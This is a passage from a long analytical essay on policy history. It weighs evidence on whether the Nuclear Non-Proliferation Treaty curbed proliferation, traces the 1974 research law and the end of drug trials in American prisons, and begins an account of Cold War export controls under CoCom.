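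Until other suppliers adopted the same rule, a buyer who disliked the American terms could buy elsewhere. Glenn did not accept this as a reason to wait. *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell 1999), a legislative history by one of Glenn's former aides, reports that he argued many common rules had begun as American ones. Full inspections eventually became a common rule too. The suppliers' group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because it could not agree on them, but adopted them in 1992, after the Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq had got with a secret weapons programme.

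## Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries has not come true. There were four when he made it in 1963, and with China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea there are now nine. More than 190 countries have joined the NPT, and according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, none has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

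These numbers alone are weak evidence that the treaty worked. A country that never wanted the bomb could sign, give up almost nothing, and get help with civil nuclear technology in return. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and sign, while the ten that want them stay out and build them. Every member would keep its promise and every non-member would have the bomb, even though the treaty had changed nothing. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because members and non-members differed before anyone signed.

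The treaty can only have restrained governments that wanted the bomb, or came to want it later. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes reluctant members that signed under pressure from allies and were then hindered by inspections. In other countries, a later government regretted the commitment. The Shah's government ratified the treaty for Iran in 1970, and the Islamic Republic that replaced it began a weapons programme in the 1980s. Outsiders cannot easily tell which members want the bomb, because all of them claim not to. South Korea ratified in April 1975, four months after President Park had secretly decided to build one.

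### Estimating the treaty's effect

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year from 1970 to 2000, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, partly from a measure of how willing it was to join treaties in general. They then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. Any later difference between two such countries is easier to attribute to the treaty.

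Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. If these estimates are right, membership prevented about five sixths of the weapons programmes that members would otherwise have pursued.

The estimate depends on whether Fuhrmann and Lupu's model captures how much a government wanted the bomb. A government may readily join treaties on trade or the sea while hiding an interest in nuclear weapons, since admitting it would bring suspicion and pressure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that they could not measure everything, and calculated that a missing factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. A weaker one could still mean that the true effect is much smaller.

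Researchers disagree about whether the treaty had any effect on proliferation. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because so few governments have tried to build a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result. The programmes were also secret, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended.

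Better data would not solve the selection problem, because a clean test would require assigning treaty membership by lottery or rerunning history without the treaty. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such questions "fundamentally unidentified", and CSIS suggests that this may be one of them. The objection applies equally to the seven studies and the six, and with so few cases, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Fuhrmann and Lupu's work is good evidence that the treaty helped, but not of how much it helped. To learn more, we have to look at what stopped particular governments from acquiring nuclear weapons.

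### Sanctions and the countries that never started

The NPT contains no penalties. The United States imposed many of its own, especially after Congress began passing sanctions laws in the 1970s. These sanctions appear to have failed against the countries they were imposed on. Pakistan, for example, still built a bomb.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argued that this record is misleading. He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and every episode of American non-proliferation sanctions he could identify. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions had failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other governments from starting them.

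Counting only imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions prevent proliferation, because the threat alone may deter governments. Suppose ten governments want the bomb, and a credible threat of sanctions deters the eight that depend on American trade or protection. The other two build the bomb despite American sanctions. A count of imposed sanctions would show two failures in two attempts and omit the eight programmes that the threat stopped.

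South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the threat was credible, and both gave up in the late 1970s. Both had hostile neighbours and so had real reasons to want the bomb. Hersman and Peters found in *Nuclear U-Turns* that they stopped under tremendous American pressure. Bell et al. (2023) add West Germany and Sweden to the allies that Washington coerced or persuaded. Cases like these are needed to credit the rules with preventing proliferation, though American protection gave the rules much of their force.

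Miller extended the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) reviewed it in *Roundtable XI-9* and mostly found the evidence on sanctions convincing. But one reviewer, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. He argued that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have let its own friends have it too. Both superpowers would then have lost influence, so they did better by stopping everyone.

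These explanations still leave some room for crediting the treaty. The superpowers wrote it together, and it gave them a common standard and inspectors who could report violations. It would probably have restrained fewer governments without American pressure, but it also helped Washington justify that pressure and detect cheating.

A threat also deters only if a government that gives up its programme escapes punishment. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the think tank CNAS, Miller warned that the United States had repeatedly failed to meet this condition. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that year, and in 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. In 2018 President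 Trump left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

### Why power reactors seldom led to weapons

Few countries with nuclear power programmes have gone on to pursue nuclear weapons, although Article IV, the right to civil nuclear technology, looked like the treaty's most dangerous concession. It looked dangerous because a power programme trains nuclear engineers, produces plutonium as a by-product and gives a government an excuse to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 28 countries that had power reactors, finished or under construction, and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 that did pursue them after 1954, only five had started a power programme first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running,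 and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

Miller also compared how often countries with and without power reactors began weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Countries with a working reactor began one in 0.17 per cent of years, against 0.25 per cent for the others. If reactors under construction count too, the order reverses, with 0.51 per cent for countries with reactors and 0.20 per cent for the rest. But the higher figure comes from only about four programmes, and once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the difference shrank and was no longer close to statistical significance. He conceded that with so few cases his tests could easily miss a real effect, but they give little support to the old fear that reactors often lead to bombs.

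His explanation is that a power programme makes a country easier to watch and easier to punish. Reactors are large, and foreign companies usually supply parts and fuel. In declassified assessments of countries seeking the bomb, American intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power programme and 52 per cent if it did not. The United States also imposed sanctions about three times as often on countries with power programmes as on those without. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes.

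Taiwan felt this dependence in 1977, when its officials met to discuss American demands about its nuclear work. Most thought they had to give in, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had designed its power programme partly to obtain plutonium for weapons, but by the early 1960s it had found that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. Using them would mean buying the fuel from the United States and accepting American inspections.

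Companies that depend on nuclear imports have a concentrated interest in their government keeping its promise not to build weapons. After North Korea's first test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because it might endanger their plans to reprocess fuel. West German industry had taken a similar position in 1969, when it decided that staying outside the treaty would do it more harm than signing. By Olson's logic, such companies would normally fight a safety rule, but the concession in Article IV gave them a reason to defend this one.

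This restraint has failed several times. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. France did so before the United States had a firm policy against it. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities.

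### Bombs outside the treaty and secret programmes inside it

| Country | Membership | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s |
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them |
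| Iraq | Member | Hid a weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Libya | Member | Admitted and gave up a secret programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Member | Hid a large nuclear programme that the IAEA described in reports from 2003 |
| Syria | Member | Hid a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 | Tested from 2006 |

Iraq did some of its secret work next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. Estimates of how far it was from a bomb range from less than a year to a few years. The case showed how much inspectors could miss under the limits that West Germany had won in 1967. In the early 1990s the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors must also look for material a government had not declared. The Additional Protocol, drawn up in 1997, gave them wider access in countries that accepted it, and more than 130 have. The IAEA still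 largely missed the Syrian reactor.

North Korea kept its reactors secret for years before telling the IAEA about them in 1992. Agency analysts concluded that it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then. North Korea fits Miller's account of which states still try to build the bomb, since it was an isolated dictatorship with little American trade or protection to lose.

The treaty has done better than its terms suggest. It has no court to settle disputes and no automatic penalty for leaving, and it requires governments to give up a weapon they may think they need to survive. Work on nuclear weapons is also easier to hide than a trade barrier. Officials and scholars predicted the treaty's decline after India's test, after the discovery of Iraq's programme and after North Korea's withdrawal.

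Part of the explanation is that governments kept repairing the rules after failures like those in India and Iraq, although the treaty's text stayed the same. Membership also grew, with China and France joining in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, after the United States lobbied governments worldwide.

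### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran is now the hardest test of the inspections. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this figure dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

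Iran has kept inspectors away from its enrichment sites since the 2025 conflict, according to *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026). In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran to bring the inspectors back. But in September he said they had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026), and in late October he was still asking for access.

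The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but nobody can check by how much. They also gave other governments a reason to doubt the treaty's bargain, because Iran was a member and some of the bombed plants were under inspection. But the IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Iran has long said its programme is peaceful, but that has been impossible to verify since the inspections stopped.

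The dispute also helped cause the failure of the treaty's review conference, which members hold about every five years. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the draft without a vote.

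The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concluded more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

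So far, failed conferences have been poor predictors of how the treaty would fare. The 1990 conference also ended without an agreed document, yet China, France and South Africa joined within a few years. The loss of inspections in Iran is probably more serious, because no conference document can replace knowing where the uranium is. But the disagreements go well beyond Iran. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found that members were still divided in November 2026 over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

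### Disarmament by the nuclear powers

The ban on new nuclear states has largely held, but the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the treaty. The world's stock of warheads did fall, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The NPT's vague duty to negotiate disarmament probably contributed little.

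New START, the last of those agreements, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Trump declined the offer and called for a wider agreement that would include China. There is a case for including China, which is rapidly enlarging its arsenal, but Trump gave up the existing limits without a replacement. In August, Yusupov (2026) reported in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states were still resisting disarmament commitments and spending more on their arsenals.

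Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades, but only North Korea has left the treaty. One likely reason the others have stayed is that each member benefits from its neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, whatever the great powers do.

A new arms race could still weaken the ban on new nuclear states. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, an advocacy paper, argues that such a race would push American allies to build their own nuclear weapons. This is only a forecast, and Kennedy's forecast of how many states would get the bomb was too high. But allies such as South Korea gave up trying to build the bomb largely because they depended on American protection, and if they stop trusting that protection, the threat of losing it will no longer restrain them.

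## The 1974 research law and the end of drug testing in prisons

Senator Mondale's proposal for a commission on medical research failed in 1968, partly because it did not follow a scandal with known victims. Such a scandal came in July 1972, when the Associated Press reported that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing untreated syphilis in poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study began in 1932 with about 400 men who had the disease and 200 who did not. Since 1966, the Service had required committees to review experiments run by others.

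Two of the men testified in March 1973 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy. *Who Shall Decide When Doctors Disagree* (Ratnoff, 1975), a lawyer's review of consent law, summarises their testimony. Doctors had told the men they had "bad blood" without mentioning syphilis or a study. The men kept coming because they were given free meals, car rides with a stop in town and help with burial costs. When a national campaign in the late 1940s and early 1950s offered penicillin to everyone with syphilis, the study's sponsors told the men not to seek it. The men sued, and the settlement gave each survivor $37,500.

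Peter Buxtun, an employee of the Service, began complaining about the study in 1966, and in 1969 the Service asked a panel of doctors whether to end it. The panel advised continuing. Ratnoff's view that the study had probably continued because officials overlooked it was therefore too kind to the Service. Review by fellow professionals, which the Service's 1966 policy relied on, had failed in the worst case of all.

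### What Congress considered and what it passed

Senators introduced measures of very different strength in early 1973, and ACHRE lists three of them. Hubert Humphrey wanted a National Human Experimentation Standards Board, a separate federal agency with authority over experiments like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission over share trading. Jacob Javits wanted to write the existing review policy into law and leave the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in charge of it. Mondale again asked only for a study.

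Humphrey's bill would have put a board with no research programme to defend in charge of policing research, while Javits's gave the job to the department, which paid for much of that research. The department therefore had the same conflict of duties as the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 partly for that reason.

The panel that investigated Tuskegee for the department also recommended a permanent national board. Kennedy took up the idea but could not get it enacted. He settled for a temporary commission that could only advise, while the department turned its policy into binding regulations and issued them on 30 May 1974. President Nixon signed the National Research Act on 12 July.

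Under the new system, an institution that wanted the department's money for research on people had to set up an institutional review board (IRB) of at least five members with varied backgrounds, not all of whom could be its employees. If a project put subjects at risk, the board had to decide whether the likely benefits to them and to science justified the risk, and whether the researcher would get proper consent. Researchers had to explain the procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives to subjects, and tell them they could leave at any time. The department could suspend or end the grant of an institution that broke the rules.

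Researchers gained much from this compromise. Most of the people judging a project would still be colleagues at the same institution, no federal official had to approve each experiment, and the new commission would dissolve when its work was done. The Act also created federal awards for training young scientists, while the Nixon administration was trying to phase out such support. This money in effect compensated researchers for accepting the law, although Congress had its own reasons for wanting more scientists. Researchers had to accept outsiders on the boards and a law that the department could not quietly drop.

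Ratnoff objected to the outsiders because she feared that lay members would make scientific judgements they were not equipped for, such as whether a risk was minimal. She also pointed out that the regulations did not protect them from lawsuits. The second complaint was fair, but her own evidence weakens the first. An FDA group under Frances Kelsey, who had held up approval of thalidomide, had investigated 50 physicians testing drugs and found that 16 had reportedly supplied false data. Senile patients had signed some consent forms with an "X", and some forms were dated after the patient's death. Ratnoff took this as a sign that peer review works, but Kelsey's group were government inspectors from outside the researchers' institutions, so their findings better support Humphrey's board.

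Scientists found the commission useful when the alternative was a ban, although leading scientists had opposed such a commission in 1968 as a threat to research. The Act temporarily prohibited research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion, unless it was meant to help the fetus. A week after Nixon signed the Act, the Nobel Prize-winning virologist Frederick Robbins warned at a hearing of the Senate Subcommittee on Health (*Fetal Research, 1974*, 1974) that laws are hard to change once passed. He defended experiments in Boston that had tested whether an antibiotic given to a pregnant woman reached the fetus, which doctors needed to know to treat syphilis before birth. He preferred to let the commission deliberate, though he thought four months was a short time for it to consider the subject.

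The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects had eleven members, and the law allowed at most five of them to have done research on people. Its best-known work, the short Belmont Report of 1979, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and trying to do good. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The Commission had already had to apply these ideas to prisoners, where they supported different conclusions.

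### Why drug companies went to prisons

A company first tries a new drug on a small number of healthy people to learn what dose they tolerate and how the body absorbs and excretes it. These "phase 1" trials offer the subjects no medical benefit. Companies needed people who would stay in one place for weeks under supervision, and prisoners already lived that way. The 1962 drug law, which Congress passed to protect patients after thalidomide, required more testing and so increased the demand for prisoners. The law made drugs safer for the public partly by shifting the first risks onto prisoners, who had little political influence.

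*Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, describes the largest prison drug-testing operation that the Commission's members visited, at the state prison in Jackson, Michigan. The companies Upjohn and Parke-Davis had put up their own buildings there. About 800 of the 5,200 inmates were in a shared pool of volunteers, and the companies drew names from a card file when a new trial began. A committee of five doctors, two lawyers and one other lay member reviewed each trial. Staff told the Commission that the parole board never learned who had taken part.

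Conditions elsewhere could be far worse. *Experimentation on Prisoners*, a legal history (Reiter, 2009), describes how the dermatologist Albert Kligman exposed about 75 inmates of Holmesburg prison in Pennsylvania to dioxin in 1965 and 1966. Dow Chemical paid him $10,000 for the work, and he used a dose 468 times higher than the company had planned. Former subjects still reported scars and rashes decades later. The records have been destroyed, so nobody can establish the long-term effects.

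By 1973 the drug companies knew their access to prisons was in danger. The journalist Jessica Mitford attacked the trials in a book that year, and members of Congress were asking questions. In August the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association and the National Council on Crime and Delinquency brought together researchers, prison officials, lawyers and former inmates for a conference. The published summary argued that the vast majority of phase 1 trials would have to stay in prisons unless somebody found a new source of subjects. It discussed two alternatives, testing in Europe and conscripting healthy Americans. It also proposed that the FDA drop some existing rules in exchange for new protections for prisoners. Some of the conference's other ideas were sensible, such as no-fault insurance for injured subjects and a ban on trials in prisons that gave inmates nothing else to do.

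The association's president, Joseph Stetler, made the industry's case to the National Commission in January 1976. He estimated that companies ran 85 per cent of phase 1 testing on prisoners, and said that as far as he knew no prisoner had died or suffered permanent injury in company-sponsored research. In a statement quoted in the Commission's *Appendix to Report and Recommendations* (1976), he added that there were "few practical alternatives" and that a ban would take away one of the few choices prisoners had left.

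The 85 per cent figure looks too high. The association's own survey for 1975 covered 51 companies, and only 14 used prisoners in phase 1 trials. At the median company of these 14, prisoners made up half of the phase 1 subjects. Stetler's estimate could still be right if a few companies that relied heavily on prisoners ran most of the country's trials, but the survey does not show that. The survey counted nearly 3,600 prisoners, who tested 71 substances.

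Convenience was probably a bigger attraction for the companies than cheap labour, because prisoners were easy to find and supervise. Reiter writes of "tremendous savings", but the savings on pay were probably small. Eli Lilly ran a hospital unit in Indianapolis where it paid prisoners $3 a day and other volunteers $7. If all 3,600 prisoners in the survey had served for 30 days at $4 a day less than other volunteers, the whole industry would have saved about $430,000. Stetler himself told the Commission that pay could rise substantially and still be insignificant next to the cost of developing a drug.

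### Trials with free volunteers

The Commission found several programmes that already did research without prisoners. The National Institutes of Health had been using students and members of religious groups as healthy volunteers since 1954. In Baltimore, a university centre paid volunteers $20 a day to live on an isolation ward while researchers tested vaccines on them. Seventy people had taken part in nine studies there by June 1975.

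The most persuasive witness was John Arnold, who had tested drugs in prisons for 29 years and now ran a centre for free volunteers in Kansas City. Arnold reported that only about 1.5 per cent of his new subjects dropped out, fewer than in prison. Prisoners could also get contraband drugs, which might distort the results. Free volunteers cost more, mainly because they needed closer supervision. But Arnold could insure them against injury, and judging by the premiums, a phase 1 trial was only slightly riskier than office work and about a ninth as risky as mining.

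Arnold had a commercial interest in this argument because he was selling the alternative. His figures also show that the move changed little for some subjects. About 60 per cent of his volunteers were former prisoners, and nearly all were out of work or had been recently. They could leave, which matters, but many presumably came for the same reason as the men at Jackson.

Foreign practice also counted against the industry. Two employees of the drug company Merck surveyed 17 other countries for the Commission and found that none of them tested drugs in prisons. Most used students, soldiers, civil servants or medical staff, or tested drugs directly on patients. The survey suggests that some of these countries relied on safety data from American prisons, which the industry could cite in its defence. Even so, by 1976 several programmes were replacing prisoners, which Stetler had claimed was hard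 to do.

### "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?"

When members of the Commission visited the prison at Jackson in November 1975, the prisoners had prepared a statement. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) quotes their spokesman, who said that men died at random everywhere in the prison except the research unit, and asked what the Commission thought it was protecting the prisoners from.

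His fellow inmates mostly agreed with him. Commission members spoke with a sample of 80 prisoners, including some who had never taken part in a trial, and all of them wanted the research to continue. The participants' strongest complaint was that the pay was too low. Black men made up 68 per cent of the inmates outside the volunteer pool at Jackson but only 31 per cent of those in it, so the trials there did not mainly use black prisoners, as many critics had assumed they did. Prisoners also complained that officials excluded people arbitrarily, so some men may have had trouble joining the trials.

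The Commission accepted that the risks of research might be small compared with those of other jobs. It answered that prisoners were agreeing to something people in better circumstances would refuse, and that researchers should not benefit from conditions that made a drug trial look attractive. Pay at the market rate might be irresistible in a place where other work earned almost nothing, but pay at the prison rate would exploit a captive workforce. One suggestion was to charge companies the market rate, pay subjects the prison rate, and put the difference into a fund for all inmates or hold it until the subject's release.

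This argument explains well why prison trials were unfair, but it is a weaker reason to stop them. Taking away the best available job does nothing to improve the other jobs or the prison. The Commission seems to have recognised this, because it did not recommend an outright ban. It would have let Phase 1 trials continue if there were compelling reasons to use prisoners and the prison met a long list of standards, including single cells for those who wanted them, working showers, good medical care, a grievance committee with elected prisoners and no overcrowding. A federal official would have had to certify all this with advice from a national ethics body. Few American prisons could have met these conditions, but in theory drug companies would have had a reason to pay for better prisons.

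### The rules and the prisoners' lawsuit

The department closed this opening. Its regulations of November 1978 allowed only four kinds of research on prisoners: studies of the causes and effects of imprisonment, studies of prisons as institutions, research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and research likely to improve the subject's own health. Phase 1 trials of new drugs fit none of these categories. The department also left out the Commission's standards for cells, showers and medical care, so prisoners did not get those improvements when they lost the trials.

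But the regulations covered only research the department conducted or paid for, and drug companies paid for their own. The FDA had authority over the companies' trials because it decides which drugs may be sold, and in 1980 it issued a similar rule for the trials it regulates. Prisoners at Jackson who wanted to keep taking part in trials sued, arguing that the government was denying them a choice other citizens had. The FDA suspended its rule in 1981, before it took effect, and never revived it.

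The trials ended anyway. Upjohn and Parke-Davis closed their units at Jackson, and other states sent the researchers away. Reiter calls the FDA's position a de facto ban, but a suspended rule cannot explain much by itself, and the federal rules as a whole were only part of the cause. The practice was already shrinking when the Commission began its work. In 1975 only seven states reported biomedical research in their prisons, although 21 allowed it, and in March 1976 the head of the federal prison system announced that he would end it in federal prisons. Injured prisoners were suing, newspapers were hostile, and companies could see that volunteers were available outside prison. The Commission's report probably hastened the end by showing companies and prison officials that the practice had no future.

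Stopping the trials also made it hard to include prisoners in research that might have helped them, even though the 1978 rules allow such research. In 1997 New York's prisons held an estimated 9,456 inmates with HIV, and eight of them were in clinical trials, according to figures cited by the Institute of Medicine. For people with a deadly disease and poor medical care, a trial could be the best treatment available. The rules may not be the only reason for the low number, since it is hard for outside doctors to work in prisons. But a review board worried about breaking a complicated rule can easily avoid trouble by leaving prisoners out.

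In 2006 an Institute of Medicine committee, reviewing the rules at the health department's request, proposed replacing the four permitted categories of research with a case-by-case judgement of risks and benefits. It also wanted to cover more people in custody, strengthen oversight and set up a public register of all research on prisoners. Reiter supported the extra oversight but opposed the new test. She argued that overcrowding and bad medical care make it impossible to judge what a prisoner gains from a trial, and that benefits to society should not count. She seems right to put oversight first, because nobody knew how much research was going on in prisons, and a more flexible test needs closer supervision. The department did not adopt the proposal.

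### What the system leaves out

In 1991 most federal agencies that pay for research on people adopted the department's basic regulations, which became known as the Common Rule. It still applies mainly to research with federal funding. A company that uses its own money and does not need the FDA's approval can usually experiment on people without review by an IRB, though a few states, such as Maryland, have extended the federal rules to all research. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, without asking them beforehand, to see whether this changed the mood of their posts. No federal rule required Facebook to ask.

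Reiter describes a more worrying case, in which a private company contracted with courts in at least five states between 2006 and 2008 to treat defendants found with drugs. The treatment cost $15,000 per person and used three medicines, none of which the FDA had approved for addiction. One participant in Texas died, and the court recorded the death as a suicide. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, a gap that Ratnoff pointed out in 1975. This lets a company call something treatment that a university would have to call an experiment.

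It is hard to say how much harm IRBs prevent where they apply. An early survey for the National Commission, covering 41 studies in five prisons, found that reviewers rejected few proposals but changed most of them, usually the consent procedures, and seldom monitored the studies afterwards. The consent forms were often hard to read, and those for riskier studies seemed harder. In 2011 the bioethicists Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American IRBs. They found that boards often reached different decisions about similar projects, and found no study that measured whether boards protect research subjects.

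The boards may deter researchers from proposing experiments they expect to be refused, much as the expectation of sanctions kept some governments from starting weapons programmes, but such cases leave no record. A board today would be very unlikely to approve Southam's cancer injections without proper consent. But boards do miss dangers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a board at Johns Hopkins University had approved. The government suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university, then let most of it resume within days. The threat to cut off funding is powerful, but doing so is so disruptive that officials can rarely keep it up for long. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the health department's oversight office made only three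 or four routine inspections a year, although the country had about 2,300 IRBs.

Meanwhile social scientists complained that the boards did too much. Boards used to reviewing drug trials were asking historians to submit their questions before interviewing a retired politician, and delaying surveys that could do little harm. Adults can refuse to answer a question far more easily than patients can refuse a doctor. Some interviews carry real risks, such as revealing a crime or an illness, but those risks are a better reason to protect the data than to review every conversation.

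The government accepted much of this when it revised the Common Rule in 2017, in a version known as the 2018 requirements. The revision excluded oral history, journalism and biography from the definition of research. It also exempted more surveys and harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, and ended yearly reviews for most low-risk studies. These changes probably did subjects little harm and gave boards more time to review dangerous research.

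Universities and medical researchers also defeated two proposals to extend the rules. One would have required consent for research on leftover blood and tissue even when the samples didn't carry the donor's name. Researchers argued, reasonably, that this would create a great deal of paperwork and make useful samples unavailable. The other would have applied the Common Rule to clinical trials without federal funding at institutions that receive federal money for other research. The final version left out this modest step towards closing the oldest gap in the system. The special rules for prisoners stayed almost as they were in 1978.

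No agency like Humphrey's board has ever existed, and federal oversight has recently shrunk. In April 2025 the health department disbanded the committee of outside experts that had advised it on protecting research subjects.

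## Exporters against Cold War technology controls

The nuclear suppliers of the 1970s argued over a few types of plant that only a few companies could build. Controls on trade with the Soviet bloc covered much more of the economy, including machine tools, chemicals and office computers, so far more companies had a reason to oppose them. According to *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 National Academies study, up to half of the civilian manufactured goods the United States exported in 1985 needed an export licence.

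### How an export control works

An export control starts with a list of goods and a list of destinations. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes the American controls of the 1980s. The control list had 240 entries on 128 pages, and many entries set a technical threshold, such as one covering devices that produce electrical pulses of more than 20 megawatts. The government also sorted countries into groups. The Soviet Union and most of Eastern Europe faced tight controls, North Korea and Cuba faced tighter ones, and Canada faced almost none.

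The type of licence an exporter needed depended on its product and its customer's country. For many combinations, it could ship under a general licence without applying. For the rest, it had to apply for a "validated" licence and wait while officials considered the product, the buyer and the intended use. A company that shipped without a required licence risked prosecution and the loss of its right to export.

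About 90 per cent of export licence applications were for sales to countries outside the communist bloc, because a buyer in Vienna might pass a computer on to Moscow. For the same reason, the United States claimed control over American goods after they had left the country. A French company that wanted to resell an American machine abroad needed permission from Washington. Most allied governments saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty and refused to help enforce it.

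### CoCom's gentlemen's agreement

In the late 1930s American companies could legally sell Japan almost anything, and members of Congress remembered this when they debated export controls in 1949. The Export Control Act of that year kept the government's wartime powers in peacetime. Officials could decide what to control without inviting public comment, and the courts had little power to review their choices. But American controls would become less effective as Western Europe and Japan recovered and began making advanced goods, so the United States needed its allies to adopt similar controls.

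CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members. It had no treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says its members probably never wrote their agreement down. They kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and argued mostly about the third. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country had to ask for an exception, which any other member could block. CoCom could not punish a government that went ahead anyway. Governments openly cited national interest to justify going ahead only about a dozen times in 30 years, though they often kept awkward cases from the committee.

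Western European exporters wanted shorter lists of embargoed goods than the US government did from the start, because they had more business to lose than American companies. In 1949 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. American companies sold little there and had few foreign rivals in advanced goods, so long lists cost them less. But Western Europe also received $6.3 billion in American aid that year, and under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that shipped embargoed goods could lose their aid. The CoCom list grew to 285 items during the Korean War. After the war it fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, as American aid shrank and trade with the East grew.

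The United States never cut off any country's aid under the Battle Act. It agreed to exceptions instead, which let it avoid punishing allies and gave European exporters some of the sales they wanted. These exceptions worked as side payments that helped keep the allies in the system. By the 1970s CoCom approved nearly every request for an exception. In 1977 it rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet American companies accounted for more than a third of that year's requests, largely because they dominated the computer market.

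French officials complained that CoCom members blocked a rival's sale until their own companies had caught up. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States did this and found none, according to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel was more worried about the rule that CoCom could remove an item from its control list only if every member agreed. A government that thought a control was pointless might have to keep it, and would then have little reason to enforce it.

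### What American business got from Congress

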